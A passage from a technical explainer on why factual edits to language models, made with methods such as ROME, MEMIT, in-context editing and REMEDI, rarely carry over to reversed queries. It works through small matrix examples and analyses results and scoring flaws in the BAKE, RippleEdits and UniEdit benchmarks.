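He then prompted the edited model with the tower's old location. It still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case it added that the tower was in Rome. This answer fits Meng and colleagues' account of recall. The prompt mentioned only Paris, so the model answered as it would have before the edit. Once it had written "Eiffel Tower", the hidden state at the name's last token triggered the edit.

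Descriptions of a subject didn't trigger the edit either. Thibodeau changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered English when the prompt named her, but still answered French when the prompt described her as the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*. That result is hard to interpret, because a model could answer French from the film's title alone. An edit that changed Jeff Bezos's native language from English to French gave a slightly clearer result. The model always answered French when the prompt named him, but answered Spanish when the prompt used "the founder of Amazon" instead. Spanish is neither his real native language nor the edited one.

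### The edit in two dimensions

A real key in GPT-2 XL has thousands of components, but two are enough to show what happens to a reverse query. Suppose the first component of the layer's output makes "Eiffel Tower" more likely as the next word. A positive second component makes "Rome" more likely, and a negative one makes "Paris" more likely. Let C be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula.

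The Eiffel Tower's key is k = (1, 0), and W has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Before the edit, the output is therefore Wk = (0, −1), which means Paris. The new value is v = (0, 1), which means Rome. The correction is

v − Wk = (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2).

Since kᵀk = 1, the update is the column (0, 2) multiplied by the row (1, 0), which is a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Adding it to W gives W′, whose rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0).

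The layer also receives a key when a prompt mentions Rome. Let this key be q = (0.1, 1), which overlaps slightly with the Eiffel Tower's key k. The trigger strength is then s(q) = kᵀq / kᵀk = 0.1.

| Name in the prompt | Key | Trigger strength | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Rome | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | (0, −0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

The reverse query fails here partly because Rome's key barely triggers the update. It receives a correction of (0, 0.2), a tenth of what the Eiffel Tower's key receives. The figure of 0.1 is invented and would have to be measured for a real model. An edit can affect related words. When Thibodeau edited what cheese is made from, "milk" also became less likely for every other cheese he tested, such as cheddar and feta. Names for similar things probably have similar keys, but a city and a tower are not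 very similar.

A stronger trigger wouldn't help, because the stored value points towards the wrong word. Even if Rome's key triggered the update fully, the layer would add (0, 2) to its output, which makes "Rome" more likely but doesn't make "Eiffel Tower" more likely. The correct answer to the reverse query is "Eiffel Tower", and the optimization that produced v never rewarded the model for giving that answer. The same holds if another word in the prompt triggers the edit, as "tower" might in Thibodeau's question about Rome.

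In a real network, later layers transform the output in complicated ways, so v could conceivably also affect the probability of "Eiffel Tower". But there is no reason to expect v to increase that probability more than it increases the probability of any other landmark.

A second edit adds the reverse direction, from Rome to the Eiffel Tower. It applies the formula to W′ with Rome's key, q, and the value (1, 0), which means "Eiffel Tower". The output for Rome is then exactly (1, 0). The output for the Eiffel Tower moves only from (0, 1) to about (0.10, 0.99), so it still means Rome. The matrix now works in both directions, but each direction needed its own edit.

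### A memory that runs in both directions

One-way recall results from how a transformer uses its matrices. In 1988 Bart Kosko introduced the bidirectional associative memory, a neural network that can recall either half of a stored pair from the other. In an example from The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories*, a memory trained to return "monkey" for "banana" can also return "banana" for "monkey".

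As Kosko (2021), in *Bidirectional Associative Memories*, explains, such a network passes signals forward and backward through the same connections. Mathematically, the forward pass multiplies by a matrix M and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, Mᵀ, which has the rows of M as its columns. If M stores a single pair as vkᵀ, then

Mk = v (kᵀk) and Mᵀv = k (vᵀv).

The forward pass turns the key into a multiple of the value, and the backward pass turns the value into a multiple of the key. When several pairs are stored, the others add some interference to each result. To remove this interference, the network applies a threshold and passes the signal back and forth until it stops changing. Kosko proved that the signal settles for any rectangular matrix, although it may not settle on the pair the user wanted.

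The edited matrix in the example above would work as a memory of this kind. Its transpose has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the transpose by Rome's value, (0, 1), gives (1, 0), which is the key for the Eiffel Tower. In a real edit, where C isn't the identity, the transposed update gives a multiple of C⁻¹k, and multiplying that by C gives a multiple of k. The edit therefore leaves a link from Rome back to the Eiffel Tower in the weights.

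A transformer never uses that link to answer a question, because its forward pass multiplies by W′ and never by the transpose. Training does multiply by transposed matrices to send corrections back through the layers, but only to work out how to adjust the weights.

Adding a transposed step to the layer wouldn't be enough to fix this. A reverse query supplies Rome's key, but the transpose needs Rome's value. Even with that value, the transpose would return the Eiffel Tower's key, and the network has no step that converts that key into the words "Eiffel Tower". In Kosko's network, by contrast, both halves of a pair are patterns that a user can enter and read directly.

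### Whether one-way edits show one-way storage

Thibodeau concludes that a transformer stores the key for the Eiffel Tower separately from the key for Rome, and that what people regard as one fact may be several facts for the model. Meng and colleagues also say the model stores the two directions separately. This may be true, but ROME's failure on reverse queries isn't good evidence for it. The calculation above doesn't depend on how the model stored the tower's location during pretraining, so a ROME edit would probably fail in reverse even if the model had stored all its own facts in a form that worked both ways.

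Thibodeau's question about Paris seems more informative, since it concerns a fact the model learned in training. If the model had used one stored item both to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and to name the famous tower in Paris, replacing that item should have changed both answers, but only the first changed. This argument works only if ROME replaces what the model had stored.

Meng and colleagues had some evidence that ROME works by replacing a stored fact. They tried the edit at different layers and tokens, and it worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. But they compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. If ROME replaces a stored fact, an edit should be more successful in a layer where tracing finds that particular fact.

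They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applied ROME to each at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

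One weakness of this comparison is that nearly every edit succeeded at all but the last layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the others. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including paraphrases and effects on neighbouring subjects. Tracing was also of little use for predicting success when they tried erasing or strengthening facts.

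The high scores are a problem for the idea that ROME replaces a stored fact, because the edits worked even though tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers normally edit. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that a change in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in earlier or later layers. They think causal tracing is a reasonable way to study which hidden states carry a fact, but that editing addresses a different question.

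If they are right about overriding, the edit may have left the original fact about Paris unchanged. When a prompt names the Eiffel Tower, the edit pushes the model towards "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh the original fact. When a prompt mentions only Paris, nothing triggers the edit, and the model names the tower as before. Thibodeau would therefore have seen the same answers whether the model had stored the original fact once or twice.

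Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same kind of failure. They tested the claim that feed-forward layers store facts like a key-value memory. One of their tests, bijective symmetry, requires an edit to a one-to-one relation to hold in reverse as well. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still output that Rome was the capital of Italy.

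They repeated the test on two relations, "capital of", which starts from the city, and "capital", which starts from the country. Niu and colleagues report these results for ROME:

| Model | Relation edited | Forward success | Reverse success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | capital of | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | capital | 99.79% | 25.17% |
| Llama-2 7B | capital of | 100% | 33.40% |
| Llama-2 7B | capital | 100% | 33.64% |

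The reverse scores are low, but higher than one would expect from how the edit works. The results don't include scores for the unedited models, so it is unclear how much of the reverse success came from the edits.

Niu and colleagues also found that ROME depends on the exact wording of an edit. After they edited the model to say that a lawyer, not a dentist, should treat a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Edits to grammar were similarly limited. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The change carried over to "The authors near the dancers" but not to "The pilots near the dancers". In BERT, an older language model, they found a single neuron associated with "these" and "those". Switching it off made plural words less likely, along with "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often appears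 with plural nouns.

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns in how words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. The grammar results show that a successful ROME edit isn't a sign that the matrix held a fact, since ROME can write other associations between words just as well. The symmetry test supports their conclusion less well. It shows that what ROME writes falls short of knowledge, but ROME computes the pairs it writes with its own formula, and pretraining may have stored the model's original facts in some other way.

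## Editing benchmarks that ask the question in both directions

Thibodeau tested the reverse direction on a few edits, and Niu and colleagues tested it on two relations. Editing benchmarks cover hundreds or thousands of edits and many more methods, but their results differ widely. After ROME edits, GPT-J answers fewer than 3% of reverse queries correctly in one benchmark and 46% in another. Most of this gap probably comes from how the benchmarks choose their questions and score the answers.

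### The Paris edit and its test questions

Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), specifically to test reversal. An earlier version of their paper, *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023), tested fewer editing methods and also proposed a new one.

To construct an edit, they take two facts with the same relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, they take (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England), and the edit then gives Paris the object that belongs to London. ChatGPT wrote the sentence templates for each relation and its inverse. The Paris edit comes with these prompts, among others:

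| Purpose | Prompt | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | Paris is the capital of | France | England |
| Rewording | Paris is the political center of which country? | France | England |
| Neighbouring fact | Marseille is the city of which country? | France | France |
| Reverse query | What is the capital of England? | London | Paris |
| Reverse statement, yes or no | Whether the capital of England is Paris? | no | yes |

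One part of the benchmark has 4,694 edits across 25 one-to-one and one-to-many relations and uses both kinds of reverse test. The other part has 3,184 edits across 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, for which only the yes-or-no test makes sense.

BAKE keeps only edits for which the unedited model knows the old reverse answer, so both reverse scores are zero before editing. The forward scores start above zero. The unedited Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 16.94% of the forward queries.

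The reverse-QA score is the share of edits for which the model answers the reverse query with the edited subject, here Paris. In the current version, Paris has to be the model's most probable answer. The earlier version required only that

P(Paris | What is the capital of England?) > P(London | What is the capital of England?).

The reverse-judgment score is the share of edits for which the model prefers "yes" to "no" when the prompt gives the reversed statement.

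### Results by editing method

Xu and colleagues report these percentages for Llama-2 7B on the part of BAKE that uses both reverse tests:

| Method | Forward query | Reworded forward query | Reverse-QA | Reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 97.85 | 90.46 | 0.27 | 8.11 |
| ROME | 99.39 | 95.26 | 0.32 | 41.06 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.11 | 92.94 | 0.81 | 37.55 |
| GRACE | 98.05 | 28.85 | 2.54 | 41.88 |
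| WISE | 99.71 | 88.42 | 3.12 | 43.87 |
| In-context editing | 96.34 | 90.89 | 45.79 | 76.45 |

AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, restricts each weight change to directions that have little effect on the model's existing knowledge. GRACE keeps a list of edits outside the original weights and replaces a hidden state when it is close enough to an entry on the list. WISE stores edits in a separate memory module.

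These methods work in quite different ways, but all of them do well on the forward query and almost never produce the subject when asked in reverse. The same was true on a newer model, Llama-3 8B, where AlphaEdit scored 98.45% on forward queries, 0.88% on reverse-QA and 30.24% on reverse judgment.

In-context editing was the only method that often produced the right subject, with a reverse-QA score of 51.78% on Llama-3 8B. BAKE tested a version called IKE. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how IKE uses three kinds of worked examples, called copy, update and retain, to show the model when to give a new answer and when to keep an old one. In their own tests, Yao and colleagues used the 32 examples, out of 10,000, that were most similar to the edit.

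In-context editing still fails about half the time here, which is surprising because GPT-3 almost always reversed the invented facts that Berglund and colleagues put in its prompt. Adding context to the prompts of models with edited weights gave mixed results.

### Competition from London

Because London competes with Paris as the answer to the reverse query, a score near zero could hide a real effect of the edit.

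Suppose an unedited model gives London a probability of 0.9 as the capital of England, and Paris a probability of 0.001. If an edit makes Paris 100 times as likely relative to every other answer, its probability rises to about 0.09 while London's falls only to about 0.82, so the edit scores zero.

Ma, Gu and colleagues checked for such hidden gains by comparing average log-probabilities before and after editing. In Llama-2, editing did not make the desired answer more likely on average, and some methods made it less likely. The old answer's probability hardly changed, except with the KN method. The methods therefore weren't raising the probability of Paris to just below that of London.

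This agrees with the calculation in the Eiffel Tower example, where a prompt that names only the city barely triggers the edit. Gains on some edits can cancel out losses on others in an average, and the comparison doesn't include a third city, which would show whether Paris did any better than an unrelated answer. But a large, consistent gain would have been visible.

The exception, KN, shows how a comparison between two answers can mislead. KN looks for individual neurons that contribute to a fact and changes the weights attached to them. In Llama-2, it made the desired answer less likely but also narrowed the gap between the two answers, and its reverse-QA score was 12.70%, compared with 0.26% for ROME. On GPT-J, KN scored 41.08% on reverse-QA but only 38.99% in the forward direction. Since KN seldom implants the fact, it is very unlikely to have made the fact reversible. It more likely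 disrupted the model's knowledge of the old answer. If an edit leaves London and Paris about equally likely, each will receive the higher probability about half the time.

Competition from the old answer is a plausible reason for many of the failures of in-context editing. The prompt contains the new fact, but the model's weights still strongly associate England with London. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon facts from the prompt when challenged, which fits this explanation, although BAKE doesn't include such challenges.

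Some reverse queries in BAKE also have more than one right answer. One edit changes Hazel Hawke's spouse from Bob Hawke to Norodom Sihanouk, and the reverse prompt is "Norodom Sihanouk, who is the spouse of". Sihanouk had several wives, so a model could learn the edit and still name one of the others.

### How much a "yes" is worth

The reverse-judgment scores look more encouraging. After a ROME edit, Llama-2 accepts the reversed statement 41.06% of the time, up from 0% before it. Ma, Gu and colleagues conclude that these scores also show a serious weakness, since the model still rejects most of the reversed statements. Even these scores may overstate how much the models have learned.

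After an edit, the right answer to every judgment prompt is "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100%. BAKE reports no control for this. Its prompts about neighbouring facts test whether an edit has changed unrelated knowledge, but their answers are names or places, so they wouldn't detect a general shift towards "yes". A simple control would be to ask the edited model whether the capital of England is Madrid. If it said "yes" to Paris 41% of the time and to Madrid 35%, only six percentage points would be specific to the edit.

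The filter adds to the problem because it keeps only statements that the unedited model rejects, including those it rejects by a very small margin. Since every answer starts as "no", even a random change to the model can increase the number of "yes" answers but can't reduce it. Some increase from zero is therefore likely even if the edit teaches the model nothing about the reverse direction. Reverse-QA in the current version is much less sensitive to this, because a random change would have to make one particular name the most probable answer.

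On Llama-2, GRACE edits carried over to only 28.85% of reworded forward questions, yet the model accepted 41.88% of the reversed statements, slightly more than after ROME edits. If an edit usually fails to carry over to another wording of the same question, it is hard to see why it would carry over to the reversed statement more often. The simplest explanation is that the model accepted some of the reversed statements for reasons that have little to do with the edited fact.

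We can't dismiss all the judgment scores on these grounds, because the methods differ too much. In the first tests on GPT-J, MEND scored 0.35% and ROME scored 33.89%. Yet MEND, which uses a second network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a small weight change, had a forward score of 94.29%, so an effective edit doesn't automatically make a model say "yes". Ma, Gu and colleagues noticed that gradient-based methods generally did worse on judgment than methods that first locate where a fact is stored, and suggested that gradient updates are short-sighted. Different tendencies to say "yes" could produce the same pattern, and only a control would separate the two explanations.

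Even a model with no such tendency could answer correctly without a reverse link, because the prompt "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" names the edited subject, Paris. A ROME edit takes effect at "Paris" and adds "England" to the hidden state there. The prompt already contains "England", so later layers only need to match the two. The model would then be using the edit in its original direction, as Lin and colleagues' models probably did with the facts in their multiple-choice test.

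In-context editing also scored highest on this test, at 76.45% on Llama-2. Its lead over ROME is smaller here than on reverse-QA, which would make sense if the judgment prompt helps weight edits like ROME's in a way the reverse query doesn't.

### BIRD, an edit with a two-way objective

Ma, Gu and colleagues tried to make ROME edits reversible with a method they called BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship Modeling). The idea comes from older work on word vectors, in which the difference between the vectors for Paris and France is close to the difference between those for London and England. If the hidden states of a language model behave similarly, a fact should satisfy

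R(subject) + R(relation) ≈ R(object),

where R is the model's vector for a word or phrase, averaged over its tokens.

ROME finds its new value by minimizing an objective, L, which rewards the model for completing "Paris is the capital of" with "England". BIRD adds terms that measure how far the edited fact is from satisfying the equation in each direction:

L₁ = ‖R(s) + R(r) − R(o*)‖

L₂ = ‖R(o*) + R(r⁻¹) − R(s)‖

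Here s is Paris, r is "capital of" and o* is England. L₃ and L₄ are the same two distances with France, the old object, in place of England. The full objective is

L + α[L₁ + L₂ − β(L₃ + L₄)].

Minimizing it brings Paris closer to England in both directions and moves it away from France. The weight α sets how much the new terms count relative to ROME's own objective, and β sets how strongly to weaken the old fact. As Ma, Gu and colleagues increased α, reverse-judgment scores rose at first, then fell quickly once the new terms began to interfere with learning the edit.

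The results for BIRD and ordinary ROME, in percentages, were:

| Model | Reverse-QA, ROME | Reverse-QA, BIRD | Judgment, ROME | Judgment, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.44 | 2.91 | 32.25 | 34.50 |
| GPT-J | 2.80 | 2.90 | 33.89 | 34.96 |
| Llama-1 7B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33.75 | 36.22 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 40.78 | 42.72 |

BIRD improved the judgment score by 1 to 2.5 points on every model. It had no consistent effect on reverse-QA, where two models scored slightly higher and two slightly lower. Ma, Gu and colleagues describe BIRD's performance in the reverse direction as highly promising, which is hard to reconcile with the reverse-QA scores, though they also acknowledge that models still have difficulty producing the edited subject.

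The formulas suggest why. Like ROME, BIRD can adjust only the value that the edited layer produces at the last token of "Paris". The vectors for England and for the two relations stay fixed during the optimization, so R(s) is the only term in L₁ and L₂ that can change. L₁ pulls it towards R(o*) − R(r), and L₂ pulls it towards R(o*) + R(r⁻¹). If the vector for "has as its capital" is roughly the opposite of the vector for "capital of", the two targets are nearly the same point.

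BIRD's objective refers to both directions, but the method still uses ROME's formula to write the new value into the matrix under the same key, so the edit changes only what the model computes when it processes "Paris". The prompt "What is the capital of England?" doesn't contain "Paris", so it doesn't trigger the edit. The judgment prompt does contain "Paris", and judgment is the only reverse test on which BIRD brought a consistent gain.

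### Reversed family relations

Yao and colleagues tested reversal as part of a wider study of whether models can use an edited fact in related questions. They started from ZsRE, an existing dataset of factual questions with replacement answers, and chose relations that have a clear reverse. They left out edits like moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome because they thought it would be hard to write a valid reverse question for them. They found 385 items by searching for words such as "spouse", "father" and "sister", and used GPT-4 to write the reverse questions.

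In one example, the edit changes the father of Nebaioth, a biblical figure, from Ishmael to Babur, the first Mughal emperor. The reverse question asks who the son of Babur is, and the expected answer is Nebaioth. The results for GPT-J are very different from those in BAKE, which Xu and colleagues also report for this model:

| Method | Reversed relations, Yao and colleagues | Reverse-QA, BAKE |
|---|---|---|
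| MEND | 0.00% | 0.79% |
| ROME | 46.42% | 2.76% |
| MEMIT | 47.67% | 0.17% |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 92.96% | 35.83% |

MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can make many edits at once. Yao and colleagues got similar results on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, with 48.99% for ROME and 96.46% for IKE.

IKE puts the fact in the prompt in both benchmarks, and the model is the same, so the difference between 92.96% and 35.83% must come mainly from the questions and the scoring. Competition from old answers probably accounts for part of it. BAKE includes an edit only if the model already has an established answer to the reverse query, whereas Yao and colleagues describe no such condition. Some of the replacement objects in their examples, such as "Leonor III of Spain", aren't real people, so a model is unlikely to have a strong existing answer about who their children are.

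The same explanation doesn't work as well for ROME. Removing a competitor helps only if the edit has made the right answer more likely, and Ma, Gu and colleagues found no such gain on average. The right answers in Yao and colleagues' test may have been easier to guess. Their prompt for GPT-4 contained four worked examples, and in all four the question and the answer share a name. One asks for the sister of Marian Clairmont (Claire Clairmont), and another asks for the child of Richard Seymour (Jane Seymour). Both answers are well-known historical figures, so a model might name them without having learned anything from an edit. An item from the dataset itself asks for the spouse of "Wenxi Emperor", and the answer is Wenxiu. Other items, like the one about Babur, have no such clue.

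Yao and colleagues don't include scores for the unedited model, which would show how much guessing contributes. Since MEND scored 0.00% and ROME scored 46.42%, at least one of them must have changed many of GPT-J's answers, but it isn't clear whether ROME raised the score or MEND lowered it. Yao and colleagues conclude that most methods edit a relation in only one direction, and they don't consider ROME's results a success.

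Another method, SERAC, does poorly on reversed questions for a different reason. It stores edits as text outside the model. A classifier decides whether a new question concerns a stored edit and, if so, passes both to a small second model, which answers. In another test of GPT-J, SERAC correctly answered 99.78% of the edited questions but only 1.30% of the reversed ones. Yao and colleagues blame the classifier's accuracy and the limited ability of the second model, which had only 162 million parameters. A system can therefore store a fact as text and still fail to use it in reverse, either because it doesn't retrieve the fact for the reversed question or because the model that receives the fact is too weak to reverse it.

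### Logical consequences of an edit

The RippleEdits benchmark covers a wider range of consequences. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) point out that changing one fact requires changing others, which they call ripple effects. One of their six tests, logical generalization, includes reversal. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, Prince must also be a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe.

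But logical generalization includes much more than reversal. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules that connect relations, and applied them to the subject, the old object and the new object of each edit. For example, if an edit gives someone a new mother, her other children become that person's siblings. "Who are this person's siblings?" names the edited subject, so it can trigger the edit directly. The model needs another reasoning step to answer, but it doesn't need to work backwards from the object.

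Cohen and colleagues ran the test only on edits that had succeeded in the forward direction, and only with questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The model could write up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted if the right name, or another name for the same thing, appeared anywhere in the text. For in-context editing, they used a much simpler prompt than IKE, a single sentence beginning "Imagine that". The table gives their logical-generalization scores for random facts and for facts about popular subjects, those with some of the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia:

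| Model | Method | Random facts | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama-1 7B | ROME | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama-1 7B | In-context editing | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-3 | In-context editing | 69.0% | 31.0% |

ROME's scores of more than 50% are consistent with BAKE's results. They combine reversals with questions that start from the subject, so they don't show how ROME did on the reversals alone. The more lenient scoring also raises them, since "Prince" earns credit even if the model lists other siblings first. BAKE requires the right answer to be the model's most probable one.

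A model has probably seen the old facts about a famous person many times, so the drop for popular subjects fits the idea that established answers compete with new ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these edits are harder because they affect more related facts, and both explanations could be true.

Their error analysis, however, is evidence against blaming the old answer too much. They examined 200 failures from across the benchmark for each combination of method and model. When Llama failed after in-context editing, it gave the old answer only 11% of the time, declined to answer 71% of the time, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave another wrong answer 18% of the time. After ROME edits, the old answer accounted for 20.5% of the failures. Declining to answer may also explain GPT-3's low scores. In a sample of 100 logical-generalization questions, it declined to answer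 49, compared with 28 for Llama.

These figures don't carry over directly to BAKE, because a prompt that asks a model to imagine something may encourage it to treat related facts as unknown, while IKE's worked examples always give an answer. But the figures do mean that a model that fails with the fact in the prompt isn't necessarily reverting to the old answer. It may accept the edit but decline to draw a conclusion from it.

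### Reversal combined with other steps

Few other benchmarks include a reverse test. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its benchmark with ten earlier ones and lists only BAKE and RippleEdits as testing relation reversal, although the comparison leaves out the test by Yao and colleagues. UniEdit is much larger than any of these, with 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. It covers about 2,400 kinds of Wikidata property, compared with 45 relations in BAKE and 54 in RippleEdits.

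Chen and colleagues start from the edited fact and add neighbouring facts from Wikidata to form a chain. They then choose one item in the chain as the answer and write a question that leads to it from one end or from both. If the answer lies on the subject's side of the edited fact, answering the question requires using that fact in reverse. For the Paris edit, the question could be "What is the capital of the country where Manchester is?" A model would have to get from Manchester to England and then use the edit in reverse to get to Paris. They avoid intermediate steps with several possible answers, such as "a book by Kafka".

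UniEdit's edits are real facts from Wikidata instead of counterfactual ones. This largely avoids BAKE's problem of the edited answer competing with a true one, but it brings back the risk that a model already knows the fact in both directions. Chen and colleagues therefore also score the unedited models as a baseline.

The longer questions are closer to how people might use an edited model, but they are harder to interpret as tests of reversal. If a model can't answer the question about Manchester, it may have failed to use the edit in reverse, or it may not have connected Manchester with England. To tell these failures apart, a researcher would also have to ask about each step alone, using a question like BAKE's "What is the capital of England?" for the step that relies on the edit.

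## Steering hidden states towards a new association

*Steering Awareness* (2025) writes the simplest kind of steering, the addition of a fixed vector to a hidden state, as

H ← H + αv,

where H is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The standard way to find v is to record hidden states on examples that show the desired behaviour and on examples that don't, then subtract the second average from the first.

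A researcher who wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can add a vector to the model's hidden states at the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", at the final token, or at every token. Adding it at "Eiffel Tower" changes what the model computes about the tower, and attention carries the change forward to the end of the prompt. Adding it at the final token directly affects the prediction of the next word.

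All three can make "Rome" the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They differ on the reverse query, "The famous tower in Rome is called the", which has a final token but doesn't name the subject.

### Adding an attribute to the subject

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a method called REMEDI, which steers at the subject's tokens. It replaces the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name with

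z = h(entity) + W h(attribute) + b.

Here h(entity) is the original state, and h(attribute) is the model's average hidden state over a description of the new attribute, such as "plays the oboe". REMEDI learns the matrix W and the vector b from 5,000 examples and can then apply them to new facts.

Training raises the probability of continuations that fit the attribute. For example, if John plays the oboe, "John went to work at" should continue with "the concert hall". When the model already has a strong belief about the subject, the training objective also lowers the probability of the old answer. Another term limits how much the model's predictions change for the text between the name and the answer.

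Hernandez, Li and Andreas tested REMEDI on GPT-J with 5,000 held-out counterfactual edits from Meng and colleagues' dataset:

| Method | New object more likely than old | Neighbouring facts preserved | Similarity to the original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact at the start of the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |

The last column compares what the model writes about the subject before and after the edit. REMEDI implants facts more reliably than a statement in the prompt, but it changes more of what the model writes about the subject. After an edit that made opera Leonhard Euler's field, GPT-J wrote that he was a composer born in Venice.

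REMEDI can also supply a fact when the model has no information about the person. Given only a first name and 28 possible occupations, GPT-J chose the right one 5% of the time. REMEDI raised this to 66%, compared with 55% when the prompt contained a sentence from the person's biography.

The effects spread to related properties of the subject. For example, an olive made of metal is more likely to be shiny. Adding a feature with REMEDI raised the probability of correlated features by an average of 7.1 percentage points, whereas stating the new feature in the prompt raised it by 0.4 points. But these questions, like the other tests, all start from the subject.

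REMEDI scores perfectly on neighbouring facts because it adds the vector only where the prompt names the edited subject. For the same reason, it should fail on reverse queries. "The famous tower in Rome is called the" contains no "Eiffel Tower" token to modify, so the model's next-word probabilities would not change. This is an inference from the method, since Hernandez, Li and Andreas didn't test reverse queries. A ROME edit, by comparison, stays in the weights, and a different name can trigger it at least slightly.

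As with ROME, a yes-or-no question that names the tower could still bring the edit into play, but only in its original direction.

A researcher could also run REMEDI with Rome as the entity and "is home to the Eiffel Tower" as the attribute. That would implant the reverse association as a second fact, much like a second ROME edit.

### Inverting a linear relation

Another method calculates its steering vector by working backwards from the object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often approximate how a model gets from a subject to an object:

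o ≈ βWs + b.

The vector s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer. The vector o is the last layer's hidden state just before the model produces the object. W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The number β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate how much o changes, and b is a constant vector.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J already got right. On average, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for 59% of subjects, but results varied widely by relation.

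They then inverted the formula to change the model's answers. Suppose s belongs to Miles Davis, who plays the trumpet, and s′ to Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. With β set to 1, subtracting one musician's equation from the other's gives

o′ − o = W(s′ − s), so Δs = W†(o′ − o).

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions in which W has the strongest effect, because a full inverse would amplify noise from the weak directions. Adding Δs to Miles Davis's hidden state should make the model answer "guitar".

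The table shows results for five relations in GPT-J. An edit counted as successful if the first token of the new object became the model's top prediction.

| Relation | Formula agrees with model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% |
| Musician's instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark's country | 36% | 68% |
| Company's CEO | 6% | 31% |
| Person's father | 7% | 28% |

Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across all relations. The formula did worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies, perhaps because these have too many possible answers for a linear map to represent at one layer.

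Although the calculation goes from object to subject, the edit is still used for a forward query. The researchers compute Δs outside the model and add it to the hidden state at "Miles Davis" in the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The model then works from the musician to the instrument as usual, without using W†.

The inverse doesn't identify a particular musician either. Suppose a hidden state has two components, the first for the instrument and the second for everything else about the person. Miles Davis is (1, 3) and Cat Stevens is (−1, 5). W reads only the first component, so the outputs are 1 for trumpet and −1 for guitar. The required change in output is −2, and the inverse turns it into Δs = (−2, 0). The edited state is

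(1, 3) + (−2, 0) = (−1, 3).

This state produces "guitar", but it represents a guitarist who is otherwise like Miles Davis, not Cat Stevens. Many guitarists share the first component, so no calculation could recover Cat Stevens from "guitar" alone. In GPT-J, the approximate inverses kept 17 to 243 directions of a hidden state with 4,096 components, so they too left most of the subject's state unchanged.

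For a one-to-one relation such as "capital", a researcher might be able to estimate the country's hidden state from the city and compare the estimate with the states of known countries. But the formula takes the state in which the model is about to write "Madrid". A reverse query provides the state after the model has read "Madrid", which may be very different. The transposed matrix in the Eiffel Tower example had the same problem.

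A follow-up, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applies each relation's linear map to the subjects of every other relation. It concludes that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations, rather than the distinct relations themselves. Inverting a map is therefore less likely to recover an exact subject. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, compare this linear form with relation matrices that can work in both directions.

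### Vectors at the final token

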